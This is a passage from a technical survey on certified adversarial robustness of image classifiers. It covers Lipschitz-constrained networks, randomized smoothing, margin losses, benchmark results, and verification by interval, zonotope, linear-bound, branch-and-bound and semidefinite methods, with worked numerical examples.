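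MaxMin computes the maximum of only two values at a time, so a MaxMin network needs more than log₂ d layers to approximate the maximum of d inputs closely. To represent every function of d zeros and ones, it needs a depth proportional to d. Two layers of ℓ∞-distance neurons are enough for either task. If every component of w is −c and c is large enough, ‖x − w‖∞ − c equals the largest component of x.

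SortNet combines both ideas. Each neuron adds a learned constant to each input, applies an activation, sorts the results and takes a weighted sum, using weights whose absolute values total at most 1. Sorting for every neuron would be slow, so SortNet fixes the weight of the ith largest value at (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1). For non-negative values, this weighted sum equals the expected maximum after setting each value to zero at random with probability ρ. Training can therefore zero values at random and take the maximum instead of sorting.

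### Attention

Transformers need a different remedy because of dot-product attention. Each piece of text or image is represented by a vector called a token, and attention replaces each token with a weighted average of all tokens. The weights come from a softmax over the dot products between tokens.

Two tokens with one component each, s and t, are enough to show why this operation has no global Lipschitz constant. If all learned weights equal 1, the output for the first token is

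(e^(s²) · s + e^(st) · t) / (e^(s²) + e^(st)).

Its slope in s at s = 0 is ½ + t²/4. With t = 10 the slope is 25.5, and raising s from 0 to 0.1 moves the output from 5 to about 7.3. Because t can be arbitrarily large, the slope is unbounded. A Lipschitz constant exists on a bounded set of inputs, but Luo and colleagues note that the known bounds grow with the size of the inputs and the number of tokens.

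*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) replaces the dot products in attention with negative squared distances between transformed tokens. The result is Lipschitz if the same learned matrix transforms both tokens in each pair. Ordinary attention uses two different matrices. *LipsFormer* (2023) reports that this restriction makes models worse and uses cosine similarity instead, which stays bounded however long the vectors are. It also replaces layer normalization, whose slope grows without limit as the components of a token approach the same value.

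LipsFormer multiplies each of its N residual branches by 1/N. If κ is the largest Lipschitz constant of any branch, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most (1 + κ/N)^N ≤ e^κ at any depth. This bound is enough to stabilize training but weak for certificates, since e^κ is about 148 when κ = 5. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

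### Adding noise to any classifier

Randomized smoothing needs no special layers, because averaging any classifier's predictions over Gaussian noise gives a probability p whose score Ψ⁻¹(p) has Lipschitz constant 1/σ. Brau and colleagues state this bound without proof, but it can be proved in three steps. Let f(x) be 1 if the original classifier picks class A at x and 0 otherwise, and let p(x) be the average of f(x + σZ), where Z is a vector of independent standard normal variables.

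First, differentiating the Gaussian density shows that the slope of p in a direction u of length 1 is

(1/σ) · E[f(x + σZ) · T], with T = uᵀZ,

where T is itself a standard normal variable. This holds even if f jumps.

Next, f lies between 0 and 1 and has average p, so the expectation is largest when f equals 1 where T is largest and 0 elsewhere. T exceeds the threshold −Ψ⁻¹(p) with probability p, so f equals 1 above this threshold. Integrating over this region gives φ(Ψ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the standard normal density. The slope of p is therefore at most φ(Ψ⁻¹(p))/σ.

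The slope of Ψ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Ψ⁻¹(p)). By the chain rule, the two factors cancel, so the slope of Ψ⁻¹(p(x)) is at most 1/σ. A linear classifier reaches this bound.

Without the change of scale, p has Lipschitz constant φ(0)/σ ≈ 0.4/σ. One probability can exceed another by at most 1, so no certified radius could be larger than about 1.25σ. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the certified radius is 0.61 without rescaling and 1.16 with it.

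The Lipschitz bound is certain, but the certificate is only probabilistic because it relies on a sampled estimate of p(x). If all of 1000 noisy copies of an input receive class A, we can conclude that p(x) is at least 0.993, using a procedure that errs with probability at most 0.001. With σ = 0.5, this certifies a radius of 1.23. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius rises to 1.91, but this takes a hundred times the computation. Lowering the permitted error probability also requires more samples for the same radius, and no finite number of samples brings the error probability to zero.

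## Training for large margins, and the certified accuracy reached

A non-expansive network can classify accurately and still have a certified robust accuracy of zero. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) trained one such network on CIFAR-10 with two settings of the same loss function. With the first setting, it classified 93.2% of test images correctly, about as many as an ordinary network, but its certified robust accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 was 0.0%. With the second, it classified 76.8% correctly, and its certified robust accuracy at the same radius was 61.7%.

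Their loss divides the class scores by the scores' standard deviation plus a constant t, then compares the result with the label. With t = 0, making the scores a thousand times smaller doesn't change the loss, so training does nothing to enlarge the margins. With t = 0.1, small scores raise the loss. Brau and colleagues warn more generally that a 1-Lipschitz network trained without regard to the margin gives certificates that are correct but close to zero.

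A 1-Lipschitz network certifies a prediction at radius ε when the margin exceeds √2 · ε, which is about 0.2 for ε = 36/255 ≈ 0.141. An ordinary network can reach any margin by scaling up its last layer, but its Lipschitz constant L grows by the same factor, so the certified radius stays the same. A 1-Lipschitz network can only enlarge its margins by changing the shape of its score function.

### Losses that reward a margin

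During training the true label y is known, so let M = F_y(x) − max F_j(x), with the maximum over all classes j other than y. M is negative if the prediction is wrong. The hinge loss for a 1-Lipschitz network is

max(0, √2 · ε − M).

The loss on an input reaches zero once the network classifies that input correctly with the required margin. The input then no longer affects training, even if its margin is only just large enough.

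Cross-entropy with an offset m and a temperature t is a smooth version:

t · log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp((F_j − F_y + m)/t)).

With m = 0 and t = 1, this loss is ordinary cross-entropy. As t approaches zero, it becomes the hinge loss with m in place of √2 · ε. Brau and colleagues give m = √2 · L · ε as a typical offset. A higher temperature also rewards margins well above m, which raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed test inputs that the model classifies correctly. *LiST* (2026) treats the temperature as part of the Lipschitz constant, because dividing the scores by t also divides L by t.

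GloRo, the method of Leino and colleagues, trains the "not certified" output directly. It gives this output the score

F_⊥ = max_{j≠k} F_j + √2 · L · ε,

where k is the predicted class, and applies ordinary cross-entropy to all the outputs together. If the prediction is correct and L = 1, the extra output adds the term exp(√2 · ε − M) inside the logarithm. The offset therefore applies only to the runner-up.

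EMMA, short for efficient margin maximization, gives every competing class its own offset:

log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(F_j − F_y + m_j)).

If m_j = L_yj · ε, where L_yj is the pairwise constant introduced earlier, each exponent is an upper bound on the value F_j − F_y could reach under a perturbation of size ε. EMMA adjusts the offsets for each input during training. Brau and colleagues explain that this requires a large radius against the classes that are close, rather than uniformly against all classes.

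Another approach, certificate regularization, subtracts γ · max(M, 0) from the cross-entropy. The reward for extra margin is then at least γ per unit, however large the margin already is. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, argue that a non-expansive network cannot enlarge every margin at once, so it should not spend its capacity on inputs that already have plenty. Their logit annealing loss, used to train BRONet, is

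−T · (1 − p)^β · log p,

where p is the softmax probability of the true class after subtracting an offset ξ from its score and dividing all scores by T. They use T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5. The factor (1 − p)^β shrinks toward zero as p approaches 1.

The table shows how fast each loss falls per unit of added margin when there are two classes. The comparison along each row matters more than the absolute sizes, which also depend on the learning rate.

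| Loss | M = 0.1 | M = 0.5 | M = 1 | M = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, ε = 36/255 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Cross-entropy, m = t = 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Cross-entropy with certificate regularization, γ = 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Logit annealing | 1.29 | 1.14 | 0.75 | 0.07 |

Ordinary cross-entropy does better here than its reputation suggests. Lai and colleagues found no training margin above 2.0 in their networks, and in that range the loss still falls as the margin grows. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with ordinary cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularization and 0.284 with logit annealing. The choice of loss can ruin the certificates, as in the 0.0% case, but results differ only modestly among losses that respond to the scale of the scores.

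### One training step on the small network

For the input x = (0.6, −0.5) with label class 1, the hidden values are (0.76, 0.18) and the scores are (0.6, 0.5). The margin is 0.1, so the certified radius is 0.1/√2 ≈ 0.071, half the radius needed to certify the input at ε = 36/255.

The hinge loss is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Raising y1 or lowering y2 reduces it at rate 1, so its gradient with respect to W2 is

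G = [[−0.76, −0.18], [0.76, 0.18]].

The update that keeps W2 orthogonal uses S = ½(W2ᵀG − GᵀW2) = [[0, 0.55], [−0.55, 0]]. With a learning rate of 0.2, multiplying W2 by exp(−0.2 · S) has the same effect as rotating the hidden vector by 0.11 radians, to (0.736, 0.262). The scores become (0.651, 0.431), the margin becomes 0.220, and the certified radius becomes 0.156. The input is now certified at 36/255, and L is still 1 because W2 remains orthogonal.

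Ordinary cross-entropy with the same learning rate raises the radius only to 0.111, and needs a second step to pass 0.141.

The same hinge step reduces the margin at (0, −2), where the network predicted class 2, from 0.32 to 0.07. The certified radius there falls from 0.23 to 0.05, so this input loses its certificate at 36/255. If class 2 is its correct label, the number of certified inputs has not changed. A loss summed over both inputs would discourage raising one margin by lowering the other, but a network with so few weights has limited capacity to give both inputs large margins.

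### Results on the standard benchmarks

Researchers usually report certified accuracy at ℓ2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, with pixel values from 0 to 1. At the smallest radius, an attacker can change 36² = 1296 of the 3072 values in a CIFAR image by 1/255 each.

The table gives clean accuracy and certified robust accuracy in percent for BRONet (2025) and LipNeXt (2026). Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs, and ImageNet has 1000 classes of larger ones. "Generated" means the training set also contained images generated by a diffusion model.

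| Dataset | Model | Parameters | Generated | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | no | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
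| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | yes | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 75 million | no | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
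| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

LipNeXt leads in every comparison, but the size of its lead on ImageNet depends on the training data. Without generated images, its certified accuracy at radius 36/255 is 3.6 percentage points higher than BRONet's. Adding two million generated images brings BRONet to within 0.5 points of LipNeXt, with less than a twentieth of LipNeXt's parameters.

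Tuning a network for large radii lowers its clean accuracy. Among networks trained without generated data, the older AOL network has the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 108/255, 49.0%, but it classifies only 71.6% of clean images correctly. Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt models on ImageNet for radius 36/255 and radius 1, each time setting the largest training radius to 1.5 times the test radius. The two-billion-parameter model trained for radius 1 certified 22.4% of test images at that radius, and its clean accuracy was 41.0%, compared with 57.0% for the one trained for radius 36/255.

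### Randomized smoothing and attacks

According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing are the two leading approaches to certification in ℓ2. They can be compared directly on ImageNet at radius 1, a standard radius in work on smoothing. Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of test images at this radius in 2019. Carlini and colleagues reached about 54% in 2022 by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before a large pretrained network classified the image. LipNeXt's 22.4% is far below both results.

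Smoothing certificates, however, hold only with high probability. They also take so many forward passes that most studies certify at most 1000 test images, as Hu and colleagues point out. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times faster than the standard smoothing procedure.

Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, while certified accuracy is a lower limit. Lai and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, on a smaller BRONet with a clean accuracy of 81.1% on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 36/255, 76.1% of test images stayed correctly classified under attack, and 69.9% were certified. The attack therefore caused new errors on 5.0% of test images, and the robustness of another 6.2% is unknown. At 108/255, it caused new errors on 18.5%, and the robustness of another 22.2% is unknown.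 More than half of the gap between clean and certified accuracy at that radius may therefore come from loose certificates.

The best empirical robustness on CIFAR-10 that Brau and colleagues cite is 74%, from adversarial training on 300 million generated images. This figure is for ℓ∞ attacks at the usual radius of 8/255 and is not proven. Such a perturbation can have an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, twelve times 36/255, so the figure doesn't show whether certified networks are less robust than adversarially trained ones at small ℓ2 radii. At the same ℓ∞ radius, a larger BRONet kept only 21.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the highest certified accuracy that Lai and colleagues list is 35.3%, from networks trained with interval bounds.

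### Layers, data and scale

The type of orthogonal layer has received the most research attention but makes only a small difference to certified accuracy. Lai and colleagues compared seven kinds of convolutional layer using the same architecture, loss and generated data, though memory limits forced some versions to be shallower. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 ranged from 76.4% to 78.3%.

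On ImageNet, three changes to an earlier network, added one at a time, raised certified accuracy at radius 36/255 from 35.3% to 37.6%. The logit annealing loss raised it to 36.6%, a norm-preserving pooling layer to 37.1%, and block reflector layers to 37.6%. The loss therefore contributed more than half of the gain, but its effect is less reliable at large radii. For the larger BRONet on CIFAR-10, it raised certified accuracy by 0.4 points at 36/255 and lowered it by 0.5 points at 108/255.

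Generated data had a much larger effect. Training with four million generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7.7 points at a perturbation radius of 36/255 and by 12.0 points at 108/255.

Prach and Lampert measured the effect of real data by training on subsets of CIFAR-10, with proportionally more passes through smaller subsets to keep computation constant. Each doubling of the data added about 5 percentage points of certified robust accuracy at 36/255. Extra computation without extra data helped much less, and its benefit flattened out.

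They offer a possible reason for this logarithmic growth. Suppose that the prediction for a test image depends on a few nearby training images. The probability that the nth training image is among those few is then proportional to 1/n, and the sum of 1/n grows like log n. This growth cannot continue indefinitely because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and on the easier MNIST digits the curve had already begun to flatten.

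Generated images seem to help less than real ones. Going from 50,000 images to about four million is 6.3 doublings, which would add 32 points at 5 points per doubling, but BRONet gained 7.7. Part of the shortfall may come from BRONet's fixed size and higher starting point. Prach and Lampert found that the gains from generated data eventually diminish if the network does not grow. Generated data is also not independent of other sources, since one widely used set was filtered with a model trained on 940 million images.

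Without enough training data, enlarging a network can lower its certified accuracy at larger radii. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% and certified accuracy at 36/255 from 71.2% to 73.2%. But certified accuracy at 108/255 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to robust overfitting, in which a network becomes robust on its training images but not on new ones. Adding generated images to the training data raised the 256-million-parameter network's certified accuracy to 79.2% at 36/255 and 54.9% at 108/255.

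Hu and colleagues varied the width and depth of a network and measured its certified accuracy at radius 1 on 400 classes of ImageNet. Making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised accuracy steadily from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers at a fixed width helped less, raising accuracy from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.9% with 64, and 128 layers brought no further gain.

### Whether the constraint or the training data limits accuracy

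Even the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is well below what people achieve, and small perturbations hardly affect people. Lai and colleagues blame the limited capacity of Lipschitz networks. Their argument uses Rademacher complexity, R, which measures how well a family of functions can fit random labels. They define a margin loss that is 1 for a wrong prediction, 0 for a margin of at least τ, and linear in between. If P is the error rate on new data and n the number of training inputs, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

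average training loss ≥ P − 2R − 3√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

They also show that R is at most L/(τn) · Σ‖x_i‖₂, and conclude that a small L keeps R low and therefore the training loss high.

The conclusion does not follow from these two inequalities. The first relates training loss to test error without showing that either is high, since a network with P near zero could also have a training loss near zero. Its right side can be positive only if R is below ½, and the second inequality is too weak to show that R is that low. A 32 × 32 image in which every value is 0.5 has length 27.7, so for similar images the upper limit on R is about 14 when L = 1 and τ = 2. Training margins never exceeded 2.0, even with stronger regularization, which is better evidence for limited capacity.

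Prach and Lampert tested capacity by trying to overfit. They trained without data augmentation for 3000 passes, using an offset of √2, the margin needed for radius 1. A fully connected 1-Lipschitz network then certified almost every CIFAR-10 training image at radius 1, but did much worse on test images. With their usual training, a convolutional network certified 93% of training images and 62% of test images at radius 36/255. Capacity therefore does not limit these networks on CIFAR-10, although a larger dataset might need larger networks. The 93.2% clean accuracy of their other model shows that non-expansive layers do not prevent ordinary generalization.

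Their explanation is that robust classification takes more data, and they give an extreme example. The first d − 1 components of each input are 1 or −1, and the label is an arbitrary function φ of them, also 1 or −1. The last component is δ · φ for some tiny δ. A classifier that reads the sign of the last component is always right, but a perturbation of size δ can erase it. A robust classifier also exists, since it can compute φ from the first d − 1 components, but it has to learn φ case by case. If n training examples cover at most 1/64 of the 2^(d−1) cases, a learner can only guess on the rest, so its robust accuracy, averaged over all functions φ, is below 51%.

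Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, had already proved a gap of this kind for a simple data distribution. Their result holds for any training algorithm and any type of classifier, but the gap is much smaller. One example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, while the number needed for an ℓ∞-robust one grows roughly as √d.

CIFAR-10 partly resembles the extreme example. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. The last 2560 of the 3072 components hold about 2% of the variance. An ordinary network given only these weak components classified 85% of test images correctly, while a 1-Lipschitz network certified just 9% of its training images. Combining the weak components with the 16 strongest gave 86% ordinary accuracy and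 35% certified accuracy. Ordinary networks can therefore rely on faint patterns that no robust classifier can use, however it enforces robustness.

Results on MNIST weakly support this view. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) compares six ways of enforcing Lipschitz bounds from 10 to 100. At the loosest bound, two of the methods had training losses that differed by a factor of 2.5, but test accuracy stayed between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and bound. These are clean accuracies on an easy dataset, so they do not show how the methods would compare on certified accuracy.

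The evidence for a shortage of data is strongest on CIFAR-10, where networks fit the training set robustly and larger ones begin to overfit. ImageNet has about 25 times as many training images, and widening the networks there still improves both clean and certified accuracy. Capacity probably limits certified accuracy on ImageNet, but generated images also helped BRONet there, so more data would help even at current network sizes.

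## Propagating sets of inputs with intervals, zonotopes and linear bounds

A global Lipschitz constant has to account for the steepest part of a network, even if no allowed perturbation of a given input can reach it. Set propagation, the use of abstract interpretation introduced earlier, considers only the perturbed versions of that input. Its proof covers one input and one radius ε, so the computation has to run again for every new input.

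### The interval rule

The cheapest description is a box, with one interval per component. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, store each interval as a center μ and a half-width r. A linear layer turns these into

μ′ = Wμ + b, r′ = |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. The rule is exact for each output separately, because an output is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper end and every input with a negative weight is at its lower end. ReLU, as before, maps the ends of an interval to the ends of the new one. The whole computation costs about as much as two forward passes.

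For the small network at x = (2, 1) with ℓ∞ radius 1, the inputs fill the box [1, 3] × [0, 2]. We write z for the hidden values before the ReLU and h for those after it.

| Value | Center | Half-width | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | [−1, 1.8] |
| z2 | 2.2 | 1.4 | [0.8, 3.6] |
| h1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | [0, 1.8] |
| h2 | 2.2 | 1.4 | [0.8, 3.6] |
| y1 | 2.30 | 1.66 | [0.64, 3.96] |
| y2 | −0.60 | 1.56 | [−2.16, 0.96] |

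The two score intervals overlap. Class 1 might score only 0.64 while class 2 scores 0.96, so comparing the intervals proves nothing.

Bounding the lead directly is more precise because it doesn't treat the two scores as if they could vary independently. Gowal and colleagues call this step eliding the last layer. As before, subtracting the rows of W2 gives y1 − y2 = −0.2h1 + 1.4h2, which is at least −0.2 · 1.8 + 1.4 · 0.8 = 0.76 over the hidden box. The lead is positive, so the network is robust at radius 1.

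### Why intervals are never looser than the ℓ∞ layer product

Interval analysis always gives an ℓ∞ certificate at least as good as the one from multiplying the layers' ℓ∞ norms. To prove this, let v be the value a neuron takes at the unperturbed input, and let e be the largest distance, over all neurons in a layer, from v to either end of the neuron's interval. At the input, e = ε.

In a linear layer, an end of output i results from moving each incoming value to one end of its interval, a distance of at most e. The output therefore moves by at most Σ_j |w_ij| · e, which is at most ‖W‖∞ · e. For a ReLU, the inequality |max(0, a) − max(0, b)| ≤ |a − b| applies to any two points of the interval. Taking a and b to be the two ends shows that ReLU never widens an interval. Taking one end and v shows that e does not grow either. After all m layers,

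e ≤ ε · ‖W_m‖∞ · … · ‖W_1‖∞.

The half-width is the average of the distances from v to the two ends, so it has the same upper limit. Bounding e as well as the half-width matters because the intervals may not be centered on v. For example, h1 is 0.4 at the unperturbed input, but the center of its interval is 0.9.

At (2, 1) the two methods give the same bound. With the class difference folded into the last layer, the layer product is 2.24, which also guarantees a lead of 3 − 2.24 = 0.76. Intervals give tighter bounds when a ReLU cuts off part of an interval, or when the rows of a matrix have different sums, since the norm applies the largest sum to every row.

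The advantage can be large, as at the input (0, −2), where z2 = −1.2 and the network predicts class 2 with margin 0.32. A perturbation of size ε changes z2 by at most 1.4ε, so for ε up to 0.86 the interval for h2 is the point 0 and the weight 1.4 on h2 has no effect. Interval analysis certifies a radius of 0.89, and the nearest tie is at distance 1. The smallest possible global constant, 2, certifies a radius of only 0.32/2 = 0.16.

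### Zonotopes keep track of shared causes

The bound of 0.76 at (2, 1) combines h1 = 1.8 with h2 = 0.8, although no input produces both. Only the input (1, 0) gives h2 = 0.8, and there h1 = 0.6. The box loses the correlation between h1 and h2 because it bounds each neuron separately.

A zonotope keeps it by writing every component as a center plus multiples of shared noise terms e1, e2, …, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. The input box is (2 + e1, 1 + e2), and the first layer gives

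z1 = 0.4 + 0.6e1 − 0.8e2, z2 = 2.2 + 0.8e1 + 0.6e2.

Linear layers only combine such expressions, so they lose no precision. A ReLU whose input interval lies entirely on one side of zero is also linear on that interval. Only an unstable neuron, whose input can be positive or negative, needs an approximation.

Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, in *AI2*, introduced this kind of analysis for image classifiers. Their analyzer treats an unstable ReLU as two cases, one per sign, and can carry more than one zonotope at a time. DeepZ, a later analyzer from the same group, instead encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines and adds one new noise term for the gap between them. On an interval [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the lines are sz and s(z − l), with slope s = u/(u − l). For z1 the slope is 1.8/2.8 ≈ 0.643, which gives

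h1 = 0.579 + 0.386e1 − 0.514e2 + 0.321e3.

The lead −0.2h1 + 1.4z2 is then 2.964 + 1.043e1 + 0.943e2 − 0.064e3. Its smallest value is the center minus the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which is 0.914. The true minimum is 1.00, so the zonotope removes about two thirds of the interval method's error.

Zonotopes can also describe sets that are not norm balls. Gehr and colleagues considered an image of the digit 8 in which an attacker may brighten any of 84 nearly white pixels. With 64-bit numbers, the attacker can produce more than 10^1154 different images. A single zonotope describes this set exactly, and one run of AI2 proved that a convolutional network classifies every image in it as 8. The largest networks in their tests had 53,000 neurons.

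### Linear bounds

DeepPoly and CROWN extend the idea of enclosing lines by bounding each neuron from above and below with linear functions whose slopes may differ. LeCates and Wu (2026) treat the two methods as equivalent in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*.

The upper line for an unstable ReLU follows from convexity. A convex function lies below the chord between any two points of its graph. The chord on [l, u] joins (l, 0) to (u, u), so

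ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l) for l ≤ z ≤ u.

No lower line would be a valid upper bound, because an upper bound must be at least as high as the ReLU at both ends. For the lower bound, the line αz is valid for every α from 0 to 1, since αz ≤ z when z is positive and αz ≤ 0 when z is negative. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) gives the corresponding range of α for the absolute value, which is −1 to 1.

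The analysis then works backward from the output, as *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) describes for CROWN. To find a lower bound, CROWN replaces each neuron with a positive coefficient by its lower line and each with a negative coefficient by its upper line. Substituting z = Wh + b moves the expression back one layer, and repeating both steps gives a linear function of the input.

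In the small network, h2 = z2 throughout the box, and h1 has the negative coefficient −0.2. The upper line for h1 is (1.8/2.8)(z1 + 1), so

y1 − y2 ≥ 1.4z2 − 0.2 · (1.8/2.8)(z1 + 1) = 1.043x1 + 0.943x2 − 0.129.

By Hölder's inequality, the minimum of a linear function a·x + c over an ℓp ball of radius ε around x₀ is a·x₀ + c − ε‖a‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Here the minimum is 2.900 − 1.986 = 0.914, the same as for the zonotope because both methods use the same upper line.

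| Method | Proved lead at radius 1 | Certified ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals for the two scores | −0.32 | 0.90 |
| Interval bound on the lead | 0.76 | 1.34 |
| Zonotope or linear bound on the lead | 0.914 | 1.43 |
| True value | 1.00 | 1.50 |

The free slope α matters when a neuron's coefficient is positive. For the lower bound on y1 = 0.6h1 + 0.8h2 at radius 1, α = 0 gives 0.64 and α = 1 gives 1.00, which is exact. A common rule sets α to 1 if u > −l and to 0 otherwise, which leaves the smaller area between the line and the ReLU. α-CROWN instead improves the slopes by gradient ascent on the final bound. Every α between 0 and 1 is sound, so the ascent can stop at any time and the proof is still valid. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), the optimized bounds are competitive with those from linear programming and can be computed efficiently on graphics processors.

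The lines require an interval [l, u] for every unstable neuron. In a deep network, the analysis must first compute these intervals, either with the interval rule or by a separate backward pass from each unstable neuron. The backward passes are slower but give much better results, because narrower intervals give tighter lines and leave fewer neurons unstable. For an individual neuron, a linear bound can be worse than an interval. With α = 1, the lower line allows h1 to reach −1, although a ReLU is never negative. An analyzer can compute both bounds and keep the tighter one.

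CROWN certified a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core, whereas Reluplex, an exact method, could take several hours on a network with 300 neurons and five inputs. CROWN also handles smooth activations such as the sigmoid, which it bounds with tangents and chords.

### Limits of intervals and of single-neuron relaxations

Intervals can lose precision even on a function as simple as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x between −1 and 1, each ReLU has the interval [0, 1], so the sum has the interval [0, 2], which is twice as wide as the true range, [0, 1]. Linear bounds give the correct upper bound of 1, because the upper lines for the two ReLUs, (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, add up to 1.

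Choosing different weights can reduce the loss of precision but not always remove it. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that for some datasets of three points on a line, every ReLU network has some robustness property that interval analysis cannot prove. Networks with one hidden layer cannot provably classify some simple datasets even under a weaker requirement than proving every such property.

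*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) proves a positive counterpart. For every continuous function on a closed and bounded set and any tolerance above zero, some ReLU network approximates the function to within that tolerance, and its interval bounds are within the same tolerance of the function's true range. This is compatible with the impossibility result because the network depends on the tolerance. A better network can shrink the gap but not close it completely.

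The upper chord and the two lower lines with slopes 0 and 1 form a triangle, which is the smallest convex set containing the graph of the ReLU on [l, u]. A method that uses only this triangle for each neuron cannot give a tighter bound than the linear program that minimizes the lead over all the triangles at once.

In the small network this optimum is exactly 0.914. At the input (1, 0), z1 is 0.6, and the triangle lets h1 be as large as (1.8/2.8) · 1.6 ≈ 1.03 instead of 0.6. Better slopes cannot rule this point out, but a constraint on z1 and z2 together would, because z2 can be as low as 0.8 only if z1 is 0.6. Multi-neuron relaxations add such constraints on groups of neurons, which makes the optimization problems larger.

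### Branch-and-bound

Splitting the problem into cases removes the remaining error. In the small network only z1 is unstable, so two cases are enough:

- If z1 ≥ 0, then h1 = z1 and the lead is x1 + x2, which is at least 1.00 on the input box.
- If z1 ≤ 0, then h1 = 0 and the lead is 1.12x1 + 0.84x2, which is at least 1.12 on the input box.

The smaller of the two bounds is 1.00, the true minimum.

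The second bound ignores the condition z1 ≤ 0, and most of the box violates it. β-CROWN uses such conditions without giving up the speed of linear bounds. For any β ≥ 0, the term βz1 is negative or zero in this case, so adding it to the lead can only lower it. The sum is

(1.12 + 0.6β)x1 + (0.84 − 0.8β)x2.

With β = 1.05, the second coefficient is zero and the first is 1.75, so the lead in this case is at least 1.75, and this bound is exact. β-CROWN optimizes one such multiplier per split, together with the slopes α.

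Branch-and-bound computes a lower bound on the lead and stops if it is positive. Otherwise, it splits an unstable neuron into two cases and repeats the process on each. Fixing the sign of one neuron often makes others stable. The method is complete for ReLU networks because the network is linear on the remaining inputs once every neuron has a fixed sign. But n unstable neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, so the method may run out of time. For networks with few inputs, splitting the input box is often more effective than splitting neurons.

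Exhaustive search also finds adversarial examples that attacks miss. Gowal and colleagues give an example in which an attack with 200 gradient steps and 10 random restarts, at ℓ∞ radius 0.1, failed to make a small convolutional network misclassify an image of an 8. An exhaustive search found a perturbation within the same radius that made the network classify the image as a 2.

### Semidefinite relaxations in 2026

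Semidefinite relaxation is another way to get tighter bounds than the triangle relaxation gives, and it needs no splitting. The equation h = ReLU(z) holds exactly when h ≥ 0, h − z ≥ 0 and h(h − z) = 0. The last condition is quadratic, so linear programs can only approximate it. A semidefinite relaxation replaces each product of two variables with an entry of a matrix and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite. Here it bounds the lead near one input, unlike LipSDP, which bounds a Lipschitz constant.

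Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, also require the matrix entries to be non-negative. This is valid because h and h − z are non-negative, so their products are too. In tests on 100 ReLU networks, the resulting bound matched the exact solution in 95% of cases, while the standard semidefinite relaxation left large gaps.

To save time, (DNN)² writes the matrix as a product of two thin factors. In tests, its running time grew roughly linearly with network size, while a standard solver's grew cubically. The factored problem is no longer convex, so a solver can stop at a local minimum above the global one, which would not be a valid lower bound. (DNN)² therefore searches for a separate certificate that the minimum is global, and accepts the bound only if it finds one. The paper describes the method as a step toward scalable verification, but it has not yet reached networks as large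 as those that linear bounds handle.

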